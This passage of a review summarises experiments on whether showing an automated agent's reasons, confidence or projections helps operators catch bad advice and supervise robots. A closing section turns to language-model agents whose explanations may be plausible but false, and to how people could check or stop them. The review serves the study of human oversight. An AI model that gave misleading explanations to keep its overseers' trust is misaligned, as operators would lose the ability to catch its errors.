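In all of these experiments, the extra information came with a recommendation. If the recommendation is what makes people complacent, perhaps the agent should provide only the information and leave the decision to the operator. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, using the same kind of vehicle task. Different groups saw no additional information, a medium amount or a large amount. Everyone did some missions with a recommendation and some without, and both the information and the recommendation were sometimes inaccurate.

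Recommendations made decisions faster and more accurate. Additional information also sped up decisions, lowered workload, and raised trust and usability ratings, but it significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when there was also a recommendation. This may be surprising, because people deciding without a recommendation would seem to need the information more.

Participants who received no recommendation were better at telling whether the system's information was accurate, and the researchers conclude that they examined it more closely. This didn't lead to better choices, possibly because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Someone with a recommendation can look for a mistake big enough to overturn it, while someone without one has to compare both vehicles on every measure and then choose.

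Removing the recommendation made people read the display more carefully, but they made worse decisions, so it is not an easy way to reduce complacency. This trade-off might be different with an agent that gives bad advice more often, or with operators who are better at the task unaided.

### Maintenance advice

Fahimeh Rajabiyazdi, a human factors engineer, found no benefit from transparency in a different task. *How Machine Learning Transparency Affects Decision Making* describes the experiment, published in 2022, in which 24 chemical engineering students judged the condition of parts in a hydraulic system. The decision aid was a real machine-learning model, unlike the scripted agents in the vehicle experiments, and it used sensor data to predict the state of a cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. Students chose among three possible states, in a task modelled on deciding whether to leave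 a part alone, plan to replace it or replace it immediately.

Every student used three displays. One graphed how much each feature of the data had counted towards the prediction, another showed the decision rules the model had followed, and the third combined the two. Rajabiyazdi had limited the size of the model to make it easier to understand, but the experiment provided no evidence that presenting a rationale improved reliance decisions, trust, performance or workload.

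This is a good reason to be cautious about generalising from unmanned vehicles, but the experiment is weak evidence that reasons don't help, because all three displays gave a rationale. Comparing them can show whether one kind of rationale works better than another, but not whether any rationale works better than none.

The sample was also small, so a modest benefit could easily have gone undetected. Tatasciore and colleagues calculated that they needed 73 participants for a 95% chance of detecting a difference of 0.43 standard deviations, the size they expected from their earlier experiments. On the same assumptions, an experiment with 24 participants has only about an even chance of detecting it.

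### Snowfall forecasts

A master's thesis from Colorado State University, *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use* (Short, 2026), tested much larger groups on a more familiar problem. Students advised a school on whether to close the next day, which it was to do if at least six inches of snow fell. A fictitious forecasting service predicted the amount and was right either 70% or 90% of the time. Each wrong forecast was two inches off and on the wrong side of the six-inch line, such as four inches when six fell.

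Every student made ten decisions with only the forecast and ten with both the forecast and the data behind it. The data consisted of icons for temperature, humidity and air pressure, and a map showing whether the wind was carrying the storm towards the school. Icons were red if they pointed to heavy snow and black if they pointed to light snow.

In the first experiment, with 208 students, the data always agreed with the forecast, even when the forecast was wrong. This was meant to represent a service whose calculations were correct but whose forecast was wrong because the weather was unpredictable. Students made significantly worse decisions when they saw the data. Those with the 70% service did about as well as the forecast when they saw only the forecast, but worse than the forecast when they also saw the data.

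Participants followed about as many forecasts with both displays, so when they saw the data they must have chosen worse times to go against them. However, part of the effect may come from the forecasts themselves, because each display had its own fixed list of ten, and one list may have been harder than the other.

The second experiment, with 163 other students, used the same forecasts but made the data agree with the snow that fell. A wrong forecast now clashed with its own data, as it would if the service had miscalculated. Students followed fewer forecasts when they saw the data, mainly with the 70% service, but their decisions were no more accurate, and they were no better at picking out which forecasts to doubt.

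Perhaps the students didn't know how to read the data. One sign of heavy snow corresponded to two to four inches, two signs to four to six, and so on, but Short did not tell them this, and several said they were confused. Even a student who had worked out the scale could have found the borderline cases ambiguous.

Short concludes that transparency helps most when reliability is lower. In the second experiment, seeing the data raised students' final trust only in the service that was right 70% of the time, and it also reduced their reliance on that service. Short regards the lower reliance as an improvement, because students were following about 82% of the service's forecasts.

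But matching these two percentages is not a good strategy in itself. A student who can't tell which forecasts are wrong will be right 70% of the time by following them all, but only 58% of the time on average by following a random 70% and doing the opposite for the rest. Relying less helps only if people reject the forecasts that are wrong, and the accuracy scores don't show that they did.

Most students still preferred the forecasts that came with the data (78% and 84% in the two experiments). More than half in each experiment thought those forecasts were more accurate, although they were exactly as reliable as the others. A designer who relied on user feedback would have kept the data in both cases, including the one where decisions were worse with it.

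### Do reasons help only when people can check them?

The experiments with positive results used scripted agents and mostly student participants, who usually chose between two plans. The participants also had information to check the agent's reasons against. Mercado's students had their messages, and the Australian participants had a map of the hazards.

The results may be mixed because reasons help only when the operator can check them against something else. If the operator has only the agent's own account, a wrong recommendation can look as well supported as a right one.

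Short's experiments come closest to a direct test of the explanation, since both used the same forecasts and changed only the data. Accuracy fell when the data only repeated the forecast, but neither fell nor rose when the data could expose a mistake. The difference in accuracy between the two experiments narrowly missed significance (p = 0.07), so the results give the explanation some support but don't establish it.

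The Australian results are a bigger problem for the idea that the opportunity to check advice is enough. The fuller displays in that task made mistakes about as easy to check as they could be, because a hazard that the Recommender had left out was still on the map. Yet on average, people with these displays did not reject more wrong advice. The opportunity to check may be necessary, but something else must matter as well.

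One possible explanation is how often the agent is wrong, since people who seldom find a mistake have little reason to keep looking for one. Advice was wrong 38% of the time in Mercado's experiment and 33% of the time in Wright and colleagues' convoy experiment, and in both, people accepted wrong advice less often when they saw the reasons. In the two experiments from 2025 that found no such improvement, advice was wrong only 20% of the time. The 76% correct rejection rate with Gegoff and colleagues' less reliable Recommender also fits this pattern.

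The difficulty of the check is another possible explanation. Mercado's students received the decisive fact in a message and only had to notice that it undercut the plan. The Australian participants had to find a missing hazard or a wrong number among several. They had at most 60 seconds in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment and at most 30 in the 2025 experiments. Because these experiments differ in both the agent's error rate and the difficulty of the check, they can't show which matters more. A better test would keep the vehicle task the same and vary the two separately.

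People also have to want to check the advice. In part of the 2025 experiments, students could call up the fuller display whenever they liked, without penalty. They did so on 39% of missions in the first experiment and 43% in the second, and 33 of the 161 students never did. In the first experiment, where students rated each mission's difficulty in advance, they chose the fuller display more often for missions they expected to be hard. That is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves them open to mistakes on missions that look easy. Having more money at stake did lead people to reject more wrong advice in Loft and colleagues' experiment.

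## Does adding uncertainty, confidence or further detail help more?

Once a display shows an agent's reasons, adding more information sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. The students in Mercado's study rejected more bad advice when they could also see what the agent was uncertain about. But in the first of two convoy experiments, people who could also see how old the agent's information was accepted more bad advice than people who saw only its reasons.

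### The age of a report

Wright and colleagues ran the convoy experiment twice, with a different group of 60 participants each time. Both experiments used the same three kinds of message from RoboLeader: a suggestion, a suggestion with a reason, or a suggestion with a reason and the age of the report. The experiments differed mainly in how much participants knew about the roads.

In the first experiment, icons on the map marked possible hazards on the convoy's planned route but not on the alternative route RoboLeader suggested. The researchers told participants that the alternative was at least as safe. The commander also sent 12 updates per mission, two of which meant a suggestion was wrong, for instance because a hazard had cleared. A participant who saw "dense fog" as the reason for a detour could connect it with a message that the fog had lifted.

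In the second experiment, the map showed hazards on both routes. RoboLeader's reasons were also much longer, because they covered every hazard on both routes and the weight it gave each.

| Hazards on the map | RoboLeader's message | Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | Correct suggestions rejected (of 12) | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned route only | Suggestion | 3.3 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Planned route only | Suggestion and reason | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.2 |
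| Planned route only | Suggestion, reason and age | 2.7 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Both routes | Suggestion | 1.0 | 3.8 | 1.4 |
| Both routes | Suggestion and reason | 0.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Both routes | Suggestion, reason and age | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.3 |

(The last two columns are approximate. They come from subtracting the wrong acceptances from each group's total number of mistakes.)

When participants knew little about the roads, they accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions if they saw a reason. Of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions, six had seen no reasons. Participants accepted nearly all the correct suggestions with every display, so reasons did not simply make them more likely to reject any suggestion.

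Adding the age of the report undid most of this benefit. Wrong acceptances rose significantly, from 1.1 to 2.7. The total number of right decisions fell from 15.7 to 14.7 out of 18, but that difference could be due to chance.

The information's age appeared as only a few extra words, such as "1 hour". The researchers told participants that it showed when RoboLeader had received its information, but didn't tell them how to use it. One person might reasonably wonder whether fog reported four hours ago was still there, while another might take any stated time as a sign that the report was reliable. Wright and colleagues think this ambiguity encouraged people to defer to the agent.

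Participants who saw the age answered questions about the convoy's surroundings better than those who saw only the reasons. The researchers suspect that these participants gave less attention to the route decisions because they were watching their surroundings. If so, this is a case where awareness of the surroundings improved while decisions about the agent got worse.

### When people already know the surroundings

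In the second experiment, giving reasons made almost no difference to how often people accepted wrong suggestions. People who saw only the suggestion accepted just one wrong suggestion in six, so there was little room for improvement. Adding the age of the report raised the average to 1.5 in six, but none of the differences between the three groups was significant.

Wright and colleagues conclude that knowing about the surroundings can reduce complacency even when people can't see the agent's reasons. The comparison between the two groups that saw suggestions without reasons supports this, because only their maps differed. The groups differed by 1.35 standard deviations in how often they accepted wrong suggestions, which is a very large effect.

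But the participants did not make better decisions overall. With hazards marked on both routes, they rejected roughly 30% of the correct suggestions, compared with 10% or less in the first experiment. The groups that saw reasons but not ages averaged nearly 16 right decisions out of 18 in the first experiment and 13.3 in the second. The d′ values suggest that the fuller map made people more sceptical of RoboLeader without making them better at telling its good suggestions from its bad ones. Wright's (2016) dissertation on the same experiments, *Transparency in human-agent teaming and its effect on complacent behavior*, also reports that people with the fuller map rejected more of RoboLeader's recommendations, whichever display they used.

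Participants in the second experiment had plenty of room to improve at accepting good advice, but seeing the agent's reasons didn't help them. So the experiment doesn't show that well-informed operators don't need those reasons. Comparing several weighted hazards on two routes may have been too hard to do well in a few seconds. Participants with a smaller working memory accepted more wrong suggestions, although this explained only about 8% of the differences between people. Reasons also seemed to improve comprehension among people who were good at spatial orientation and to reduce it among people who weren't.

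### Projected outcomes

*The Effect of Information Level on Human-Agent Interaction for Route Planning* (Wright, Boyce and colleagues, 2015) added a forecast, whereas the convoy experiments had added a fact about the past. It reports two experiments, each with 60 paid participants recruited through the University of Central Florida, 20 for each display. Participants directed a simulated team of soldiers through a city, choosing among three routes at each of ten points. The software gave information about the routes but didn't recommend one, so the experiments tested planning, not whether people could reject bad advice.

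The simplest display coloured the routes red, yellow or green according to how much time and energy they would take. The middle display added the exact figures, as text and as a bar graph. The most detailed display added a second graph, which projected the resources needed for the whole mission if the participant kept choosing similar routes.

In the first experiment, participants had to finish with at least five units of the soldiers' energy left. All of them did, and the display made no significant difference to how much energy they used. The second experiment added a robot, which had to finish with at least ten units each of battery and fuel.

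Bhaskara interprets the second experiment as evidence that the projection may have harmed performance, because participants used more of the robot's fuel with the fullest display (87.6 units on average) than with the middle one (85.5). They used the most with the plainest display (88.7). But the overall difference between displays was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053), and a simple test on the published averages suggests that the gap between the two fuller displays could be due to chance.

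However, more participants completed the mission with the fullest display. Twelve of the 20 participants with the plainest display ran the robot's battery or fuel too low, compared with five with the middle display and three with the fullest. Completion is the better measure of performance because participants had to keep a minimum reserve and gained nothing by saving more. Someone who can see that the fuel will last has no need to economise. The study is therefore poor evidence that the fullest display lowered performance.

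Fuller displays made people slower. In the second experiment, participants spent an average of 92 seconds on their ten decisions with the plainest display, 158 with the middle one and 183 with the fullest. The gap had almost disappeared by the tenth decision, so much of the extra time seems to have come from learning to use the display.

Most participants who had the projection did not find it useful, possibly because the researchers hadn't trained them well enough to use it. In the second experiment, people with the fullest display split about evenly among four sources of information, including gauges that were poorly suited to comparing routes. Wright and colleagues take this as a sign that people struggled to work out what mattered. The researchers did not measure workload, so they can't say whether the display felt overwhelming.

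### How confident is the agent?

A simpler addition is a label showing how confident the agent is in each recommendation. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in 2024 with 131 undergraduates and the scripted Recommender, which was right on 75% of missions. Each student completed 100 missions with a plainer display and 100 with a fuller one showing the Recommender's calculations. For 67 students, every recommendation also carried the label "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that the labels meant 90% and 60% confident, and the labels were accurate.

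The fuller display improved almost every measure. Students accepted 91% of the correct advice, up from 86%, and d′ rose from 1.81 to 2.15. They decided about a second faster, and workload fell from 4.5 to 4.2 on a ten-point scale. Ratings for trust and usability also rose slightly. The exception was again how often students rejected wrong advice, which was 73% of the time with the fuller display and 72% with the plainer one.

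The confidence labels had no overall effect on any of these measures. The rates of acceptance and rejection imply that students made the right choice about 85% of the time with labels and 84% without them. But the students who saw the labels did pay attention to them:

| Label | Advice that was right | Correct advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Right choices (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
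| Somewhat confident | 60% | 87% | 74% | 82% |
| Highly confident | 90% | 91% | 64% | 88% |

When the Recommender's label showed lower confidence, students took longer, reported more workload and were more willing to reject its advice. They caught more errors but also rejected more good advice, so their ability to tell good advice from bad (d′) was about the same with either label. Each label appeared on half of the missions, so the two shifts roughly cancelled out in the averages.

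A label like this shows how often to expect a mistake, but not which recommendation contains one. Even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than wrong, so the label alone was not a good enough reason to reject it, and students still had to find any errors themselves. Tatasciore and colleagues had thought that low confidence might prompt people to study the Recommender's calculations more closely, which would make the fuller display especially useful on those missions, but they found no sign of this.

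The wrong recommendations labelled "highly confident" are a particular concern. There were only five in every 100 missions, and students caught fewer of them than of the other errors. If an agent has no information about a hazard, its confidence rating may not account for that gap, so the rating could be high when the operator most needs to check.

### Would a different format work better?

Two labels express confidence only coarsely, and people can misread verbal categories, although the students knew the percentages behind the words. More precise formats haven't reliably done better. Tatasciore and colleagues describe experiments from 2017 and 2019 in which Megan Bartlett and Jason McCarley asked people to judge whether an image contained more blue or orange dots. An automated aid expressed the strength of its evidence as a numerical rating, a likelihood ratio such as 39:1, or a percentage.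 None of these formats improved how people used the aid.

Two other lines of research had better results. In 2006, John McGuirl and Nadine Sarter studied pilots' decisions about ice forming on their aircraft in flight. Some pilots saw a graph of the decision aid's confidence, which changed from case to case, while others knew only its overall reliability. Those with the graph were less likely to follow wrong advice. The results may differ from those of the 2024 experiment because low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so rejecting it was usually the right choice. Some pilots rejected all of it, including the advice that was right.

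Rebecca Wiczorek and Dietrich Manzey found benefits from alarms with a middle level, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". Their participants were doing another task at the same time. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that a graded warning may be more useful to busy people, who can't check everything and need to know where to look first. Students who had only the vehicle task could check every recommendation, so they needed such a guide less.

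Which probability an interface shows may matter as much as whether it appears as a word or a number. In every 100 missions of the 2024 experiment, 50 recommendations carried the "somewhat confident" label and 20 of those were wrong. An operator deciding whether to accept a recommendation with that label needs to know this 40% error rate. There were 25 wrong recommendations in total, so 80% of the errors had the label. An operator who mistook the 80% for the error rate would reject far too much good advice.

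Mercado's students saw uncertainty about specific things, such as a statement that fog might affect a vehicle's speed, whereas a confidence label covers the whole recommendation without identifying a weak point. This difference may be why uncertainty helped Mercado's students catch errors and confidence labels didn't help in 2024, but the two experiments also differed in their tasks, displays and error rates. Uncertainty about specific things hasn't always helped, either. In an experiment with a robotic squad member, adding it to a display that already showed predicted outcomes did not further improve people's awareness.

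### Is there a best amount of information?

Wright and colleagues predicted that performance in the convoy experiments would follow an inverted U, rising when people saw the agent's reasons and falling when they saw more. They borrowed the idea from research on stress, where people often perform best under moderate demands. They expected too much information to overload people and push them back towards accepting whatever the agent suggested.

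The first convoy experiment fits this prediction well for wrong acceptances, but other results don't:

- In the second convoy experiment, there was no significant difference between displays.
- In the soldier experiment with the robot, people took longest with the fullest display but were most likely to complete the mission.
- In Mercado's experiment, correct rejections kept rising up to the fullest display.

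The 2024 experiment can't test the idea, because it compared only two displays and showing a curve takes at least three amounts of information. Even with three displays, the middle one would come out best a third of the time by chance if all three were equally good.

A more basic problem is that these displays differ in the kind of information they show as well as the amount. One adds a time, another a forecast and another a list of uncertainties. If they are ranked from least to most information, a drop at the top may therefore be due to what the researchers added last rather than the total amount.

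### Too much, unclear or irrelevant?

The harm in the first convoy experiment may have occurred because participants had too much to read, because they did not know what the age of the report meant, or because it distracted them from the facts that mattered. The commander's messages showed whether a hazard was still a problem, so participants could find the right answer without knowing the report's age.

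The amount of text is the least convincing of these explanations. The age added very little text, and people who saw it did not report a higher overall workload. They reported less time pressure than the other groups. The reasons in the second experiment were much longer than the reason and age together in the first, yet people who saw them accepted far fewer wrong suggestions (0.9 compared with 2.7). The fuller map may explain some of that difference. Still, Wright and colleagues had expected the longest messages to cause the most overload, and people who saw those messages did not accept more wrong suggestions than people in the first experiment.

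The one sign of overload comes from the second experiment, where people who saw the age of the report spotted fewer threats around the convoy than the other two groups did. The extra information may have distracted them from the cameras, but it could just as easily have done so because it was confusing as because there was too much of it.

It isn't clear that people who saw the age were complacent, either. When the suggestion was wrong, they took about as long to decide as people who saw only the reasons. The researchers cite faster mistaken acceptances in the second experiment as a sign of complacency, but they report two averages for the group that saw the age, 12.4 and 15.7 seconds. The group that saw only reasons took 14.4 seconds, which falls between the two. People may have accepted bad advice because they thought about the age and drew the wrong conclusion from it.

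Ambiguity and irrelevance are both plausible causes of the harm, but the data can't separate them because the age of the report was both hard to interpret and unnecessary. A new study could give some participants a clear rule for using the age and others an equally long detail that plainly has no bearing on the route. Ambiguity would be the more likely cause if the rule removed the harm, and irrelevance would be more likely if the pointless detail did just as much harm. A third group could have missions in which the age did determine the right route, to test whether people can use this information when they need it.

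## Do transparency displays help people who monitor or supervise robots?

Many robots act without asking while an operator watches and may step in, whereas the agents that recommend a plan wait for an answer. In some experiments with such robots, displays that gave more information helped people understand what the robot was doing. The evidence that these displays improved people's performance is much weaker, and the best of it comes from two drone studies in which the operator had tasks to perform.

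### The robotic squad member

The US Army Research Laboratory and the University of Central Florida ran a series of experiments on the Autonomous Squad Member, a small simulated ground robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Participants watched the robot but could not give it orders.

Boyce, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Agent Transparency for an Autonomous Squad Member*, tested 45 college students, 15 with each of three displays. The plainest had four icons for the robot's resources, such as its battery and communications. Each icon turned from green to yellow to red as its resource ran down. The second display added coloured zones to the map, showing, for example, where the enemy might shell or where the ground was easy to cross. The third added a forecast of each resource at the end of the route, and used opacity to show which zones were uncertain.

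Each student answered 144 questions over six routes. On the four kinds of question used to compare all three displays, average scores were 78%, 78% and 76%. The overall pattern of answers differed between the groups in a combined test, but no two groups differed significantly in follow-up tests.

The researchers had left out three other kinds of question because those questions were about hazards, which the plainest display did not show. One kind was about why the robot's resources had fallen. Students with the plainest display scored 31% on it, compared with 86% and 79% for the other two groups.

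Leaving these questions out was fair, but it points to a general problem with testing awareness this way. If only the fuller display contains the answer, its users will almost certainly do better, which shows little more than that they can read the screen. There is little reason to expect extra information to help if every display contains the answer. It would be more useful to ask something that no display states directly but that the extra information helps people work out, such as whether the robot could manage a longer route.

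The forecasts don't seem to have been much use. When the researchers asked which parts of the display were useful, 12 of the 15 students with the fullest version named the current-status icons and none named the forecasts. Both the fullest and the middle display had hazard zones, but only three students with the fullest version named them, compared with 11 of the 15 with the middle one. Adding forecasts may have made people rely more on the simplest information on the screen. Boyce and colleagues suggest making the forecasts look less like the status icons.

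The results for trust were also weak. On one questionnaire, trust rose only in the group with the middle display, and a second questionnaire did not show this pattern. The researchers say the study is best treated as a pilot.

Two 2015 conference papers by the same four researchers may describe the same experiment. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Operator Trust* (Boyce, Chen and colleagues, 2015) reports higher trust among people who received more information. *The Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human Interaction* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2015) concludes that transparency helped people calibrate their trust but did not support their situation awareness. However, the 45-student experiment did not vary the robot's reliability, so it could not show whether trust changed with reliability.

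### Better results with a new display

After its early studies, the laboratory developed a small panel of icons that people could read at a glance. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017) had 60 participants use four versions of the panel while also watching for threats.

The plainest version showed the robot's goal, its resources and what it had detected around it. The second added the main reason for its current action, such as saving time. The third added predictions, and the fourth added uncertainty. In a 2016 experiment with the same four steps, which Bhaskara describes, one, two or three red blocks beside an icon stood for a predicted low, moderate or severe drain on a resource. A half-transparent block meant that the drain might be worse than the solid blocks showed.

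*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* reports that people in the 2017 experiment understood the robot's reasoning better when the display showed predictions as well as reasons than when it showed reasons alone. They also projected the robot's future state better and trusted it more. The effects were modest, with the choice of display accounting for about 6% of the variation in comprehension scores. Showing uncertainty as well brought no further gain.

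*Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016) reports the same pattern. Awareness and trust were at their best once the display included predictions. The two papers are so alike in design and results that it is safer not to count them as independent confirmation of each other.

As expected, people could predict the robot's future better when the screen showed the robot's own projections. The gain in comprehension is more interesting, because both displays in that comparison already showed the robot's reason. Perhaps a reason such as "time" means more to people who can also see how much time the robot expects to lose.

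Workload ratings did not differ between the displays, but van de Merwe and colleagues report that people's eyes rested longer on the fuller displays. They interpret this as a sign that those displays required more visual processing.

### When the robot makes mistakes

In *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020) varied both the robot's display and its reliability. Each participant watched a simulated squad cross a training course under all four combinations while looking for targets. Neither the display nor the robot's reliability affected participants' workload, their situation awareness or how well they spotted targets.

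Reliability did affect trust. Army Research Laboratory's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* (2019) reports that after the robot misread an event and did the wrong thing, people rated it as less reliable from then on, even if it made no more mistakes. Their ratings recovered slowly, but their confidence in those ratings stayed low for the rest of the trials. The fuller display raised trust only in how the robot collected and filtered information.

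The human soldiers in the simulation always responded correctly, so the robot's mistakes probably stood out even without the display. A display might help more with errors that are invisible from outside, such as a plan that will fail ten minutes later.

### Why did such similar displays give different results?

The three experiments used the same imaginary robot and the same theory, but they did not make the same comparison.

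| Experiment | Who used which display | Plainest display | Added in fuller displays | Awareness of the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boyce and colleagues, 2015 | 15 students per display | Current resources | Hazard zones, then forecasts and uncertainty | No significant difference between any two displays |
| Selkowitz and colleagues, 2017 | 60 people, all using four displays | Goal, resources and surroundings | Reasons, then predictions, then uncertainty | Better with predictions |
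| Wright and colleagues, 2020 | Everyone used both displays | Actions, reasons and expected outcomes | The logic behind the robot's decisions | No difference |

The plainer display in the 2020 experiment already included reasons and expected outcomes, which is roughly the level of information where the 2017 gains stopped, so the two results don't contradict each other. The 2020 result suggests that people who have that information gain little from a deeper account of the robot's logic, at least when they are only watching.

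The 2015 experiment was too small to reliably detect a modest effect. With two groups of 15, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about one standard deviation, which is very large. The 2017 experiment had four times as many people per display, a within-subjects design and the redesigned icons. Any of these differences could explain why only the later experiment found a benefit, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed.

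The SAT levels also meant different things in the two experiments. In 2015, adding hazards in the robot's surroundings turned a level 1 display into a level 2 display. In 2017, level 1 already included what the robot had detected around it. Pooling the experiments by level would therefore average results from displays that showed different kinds of information.

### What can people show when they have nothing to do?

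Van de Merwe and colleagues found no clear relationship between transparency and awareness or workload in the six monitoring-only experiments they reviewed. In one, people felt less workload when an automated wingman communicated that it was there to support them and correct their errors. In another, people watching a self-driving vehicle were no more aware of the situation with a more transparent display. Only one of the six, which appears to be the 2020 squad-member study, measured performance.

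This gap matters because awareness is supposed to be useful. Boyce and colleagues open their report with a soldier who glances at the robot's display, learns that mortar fire has recently hit the path ahead, and leads the squad along a sheltered route instead. The display helps the soldier make a better decision. None of the squad-member experiments gave participants a decision like that, so a display could be very good at supporting such decisions and the results would not show it.

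The questions may also make displays look more useful than they would be in the field. A student who has to answer 24 questions on every route has a good reason to keep reading the screen. A soldier on patrol isn't asked any questions, and Endsley's worry about supervisors was that they stop looking. So these experiments can show what people are able to learn from a display when regular questions prompt them to use it, but not whether they would notice the same things unprompted.

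Trust ratings have a similar weakness when people can't stop the robot, because trusting it too much or too little has no consequences for them. A simple improvement would be to give people a stop button and have the robot go wrong on some trips. Researchers could then count how often people stopped it when it was wrong and when it was right, much as they count how often people accept or reject advice.

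### When the operator has to step in

In an experiment published in 2020, Guznov and colleagues had people put a robot back on its track whenever it strayed. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the robot's shorter messages described what it had perceived and what it was doing, for example that it was turning left because of an obstacle on the right. The longer messages added the expected result, "in order to avoid a collision".

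The longer messages raised workload ratings without improving awareness or performance. This is hardly a fair test of projected outcomes in general. Most people could guess why a robot turns away from an obstacle, so they learned almost nothing from the extra words. Knowing the purpose of a turn also wouldn't help them much in noticing that the robot had left the track.

Two experiments from 2014 and 2015 by T. Chen and colleagues (a different Chen from the lead author of the SAT model) had much better results. Participants monitored several drones, steered them away from hazards by hand, and marked items of interest at the target area. The more transparent interfaces showed participants what each drone could still do on its own. One version showed the drone's past, present or projected flight path. Another used plain-language messages such as "Please control my altitude and speed, I can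 follow my flight path".

With this information, people had better awareness and lower workload. They also began evasive manoeuvres sooner and found more of the items they were searching for. Unlike the squad-member studies, these experiments showed benefits to performance as well as awareness.

The message about altitude and speed probably helps because the operator learns which controls to take over and which to leave alone, and no longer has to work this out while the drone heads towards a hazard. This is closer to the division of responsibility in Lyons's teamwork model than to an explanation of the drone's reasoning. The result does not show that supervisors benefit from seeing more of an agent's reasoning, or from any true statement about its abilities. The 2014 study is also preliminary, by its own description, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The participants in the track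 and drone experiments were not among the expert samples that van de Merwe and colleagues identified.

*The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) combined supervision with the kind of advice task used in the Australian experiments. In its second experiment, 22 undergraduates worked with an assistant that recommended unmanned vehicles and with an automated system that kept a ship on its path. They had to watch four readings for the ship and follow fixed rules to choose one of five responses, from "OK" to "Full takeover". For example, the correct response was "Full takeover" if two readings passed their limits.

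The plainer displays showed only the assistant's order of preference and the ship's abnormal readings. The fuller ones added the assistant's calculations and an analysis of those readings. With the fuller displays, accuracy rose from about 75% to 82%, and average workload fell from 42 to 36 out of 100. Awareness also improved, but only on SART, the self-rating scale.

These are sizeable gains for a small change to the screen. But the published accuracy scores combine the two tasks, so most of the improvement could have come from the advice. The ship task consisted of applying rules to readings, so a display that analysed the readings did part of the participants' job. That is a good reason to build such a display, but the results don't show that people would be better at spotting a fault the system had failed to analyse.

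In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, with 12 undergraduates, watching two agents at once rather than one at a time raised workload from 40 to 48, although the total number of tasks was the same. The fuller displays in the second experiment lowered workload by about six points. If an employer responded by giving each operator another agent, the added workload might well cancel out the whole reduction.

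### When a robot leaves the planned route

When a robot does something unexpected, its supervisor has to decide whether it has found a better way or made a mistake. *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024) tested how an explanation affects trust at that moment. The 82 participants, mostly university students, followed a four-legged robot through a virtual military mission while counting red and blue barrels that might be explosive devices. They had to reach a drop zone in time for a helicopter to deliver supplies.

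The robot kept to the planned route across a bridge in training, but turned off early in the real mission. It said nothing to half of the participants. The others heard spoken updates throughout, including a report that the robot had found a faster route because the river had dried up. They couldn't check this because the river was out of sight. The mission then either succeeded, with the team arriving two minutes early, or failed because the riverbed had not fully dried and had turned to quicksand.

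Participants rated the robot's trustworthiness from 1 to 7 at four points. Trust fell after the robot turned without explanation but held steady after it explained the turn, leaving a gap of 1.2 points between the two groups. The gap narrowed to 0.8 by the end, when participants knew the outcome. The outcome made a difference of 1.6 points, whether or not the robot had explained itself. Final ratings for a robot that turned without explanation and succeeded were not significantly different from those for one that explained its choice and failed.

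The explanation did not measurably increase workload, and people who heard it counted the barrels as well as those who didn't. Spoken updates are a sensible choice for someone who is busy watching something else, and these were short.

Kox and colleagues see the explanation as a buffer that stops people losing trust in a robot just because they don't understand it. That is a benefit if the robot is right. But just before the outcome appeared, the two groups that had heard the explanation gave similar trust ratings, although for one of them its central claim, that the river had dried up, was wrong and the robot was about to lead the team into quicksand. The explanation kept trust high without making it better calibrated. Participants had nothing to check the explanation against, like Short's students when the weather data merely repeated a wrong forecast.

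The robots being compared also differed in whether they talked at all. The researchers point out that the routine updates in training had no effect on trust, which suggests that the voice alone was not responsible. Still, people may have been reassured just to hear that the turn was deliberate. A third group that heard the robot announce a change of route without giving a reason would have shown how much the reason mattered.

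Participants had to stay close to the robot, so the experiment could not test whether people with lower trust would have stopped it, or whether people with higher trust would have followed it into the riverbed. For real missions, Kox and colleagues favour having the robot ask permission before it departs from the plan, or agreeing in advance on when it may do so. Asking permission would turn the robot's action back into a proposal that a person could refuse, but someone would have to be free to answer.

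### Agents built on language models

None of these experiments used an agent built on a language model, and van de Merwe and colleagues' search for studies ended in January 2021. Kox and colleagues expect language models to let people question a robot about its choices, which their participants could not do. Such questions might help someone find out whether the robot had seen the riverbed or only inferred that it was dry.

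Applying the existing results to language-model agents is risky because the researchers wrote the robots' behaviour and messages in advance and could make the two match. A language model generates its plan and its explanation of that plan as it works, and the explanation may be incomplete or wrong. An experiment on overseeing these agents would need to include some plausible but false explanations, give people a way to check them, and let people stop the agent before it acts.

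## Do the benefits hold for trained professionals in realistic work?

Transparent displays have helped trained professionals in some experiments but not in others, and few experiments have tested professionals. In their 2022 review, van de Merwe and colleagues found that only four of 17 experiments had participants with expertise in the task, and two of those four used car drivers. The most useful evidence comes from nuclear plant operators, ship's navigators and US Army aviators.

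Expertise could increase or reduce the benefits. Experienced operators may already know what a display explains to a student, and so gain less from it. Or they may gain more, because they know the work well enough to tell a good reason from a bad one.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, argue that findings from student laboratories may not carry over to complex work at all. Their example is the widely held view that more automation helps with routine work but makes people worse at coping when the automation fails. Much of the support for this view came from a meta-analysis of 18 studies, only four of which had participants who weren't students. Jamieson and Skraaning saw little sign of the predicted pattern in those four studies and one of their own.

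This warning is fair, but the scoring method behind it treated a difference as zero unless it was statistically significant, so a study with too few experts to detect an effect counted as evidence of no effect. The argument also concerns the amount of automation, not how much of it people can see. The effects of transparency on professionals therefore have to be judged from experiments that tested it with them.

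### Nuclear control rooms

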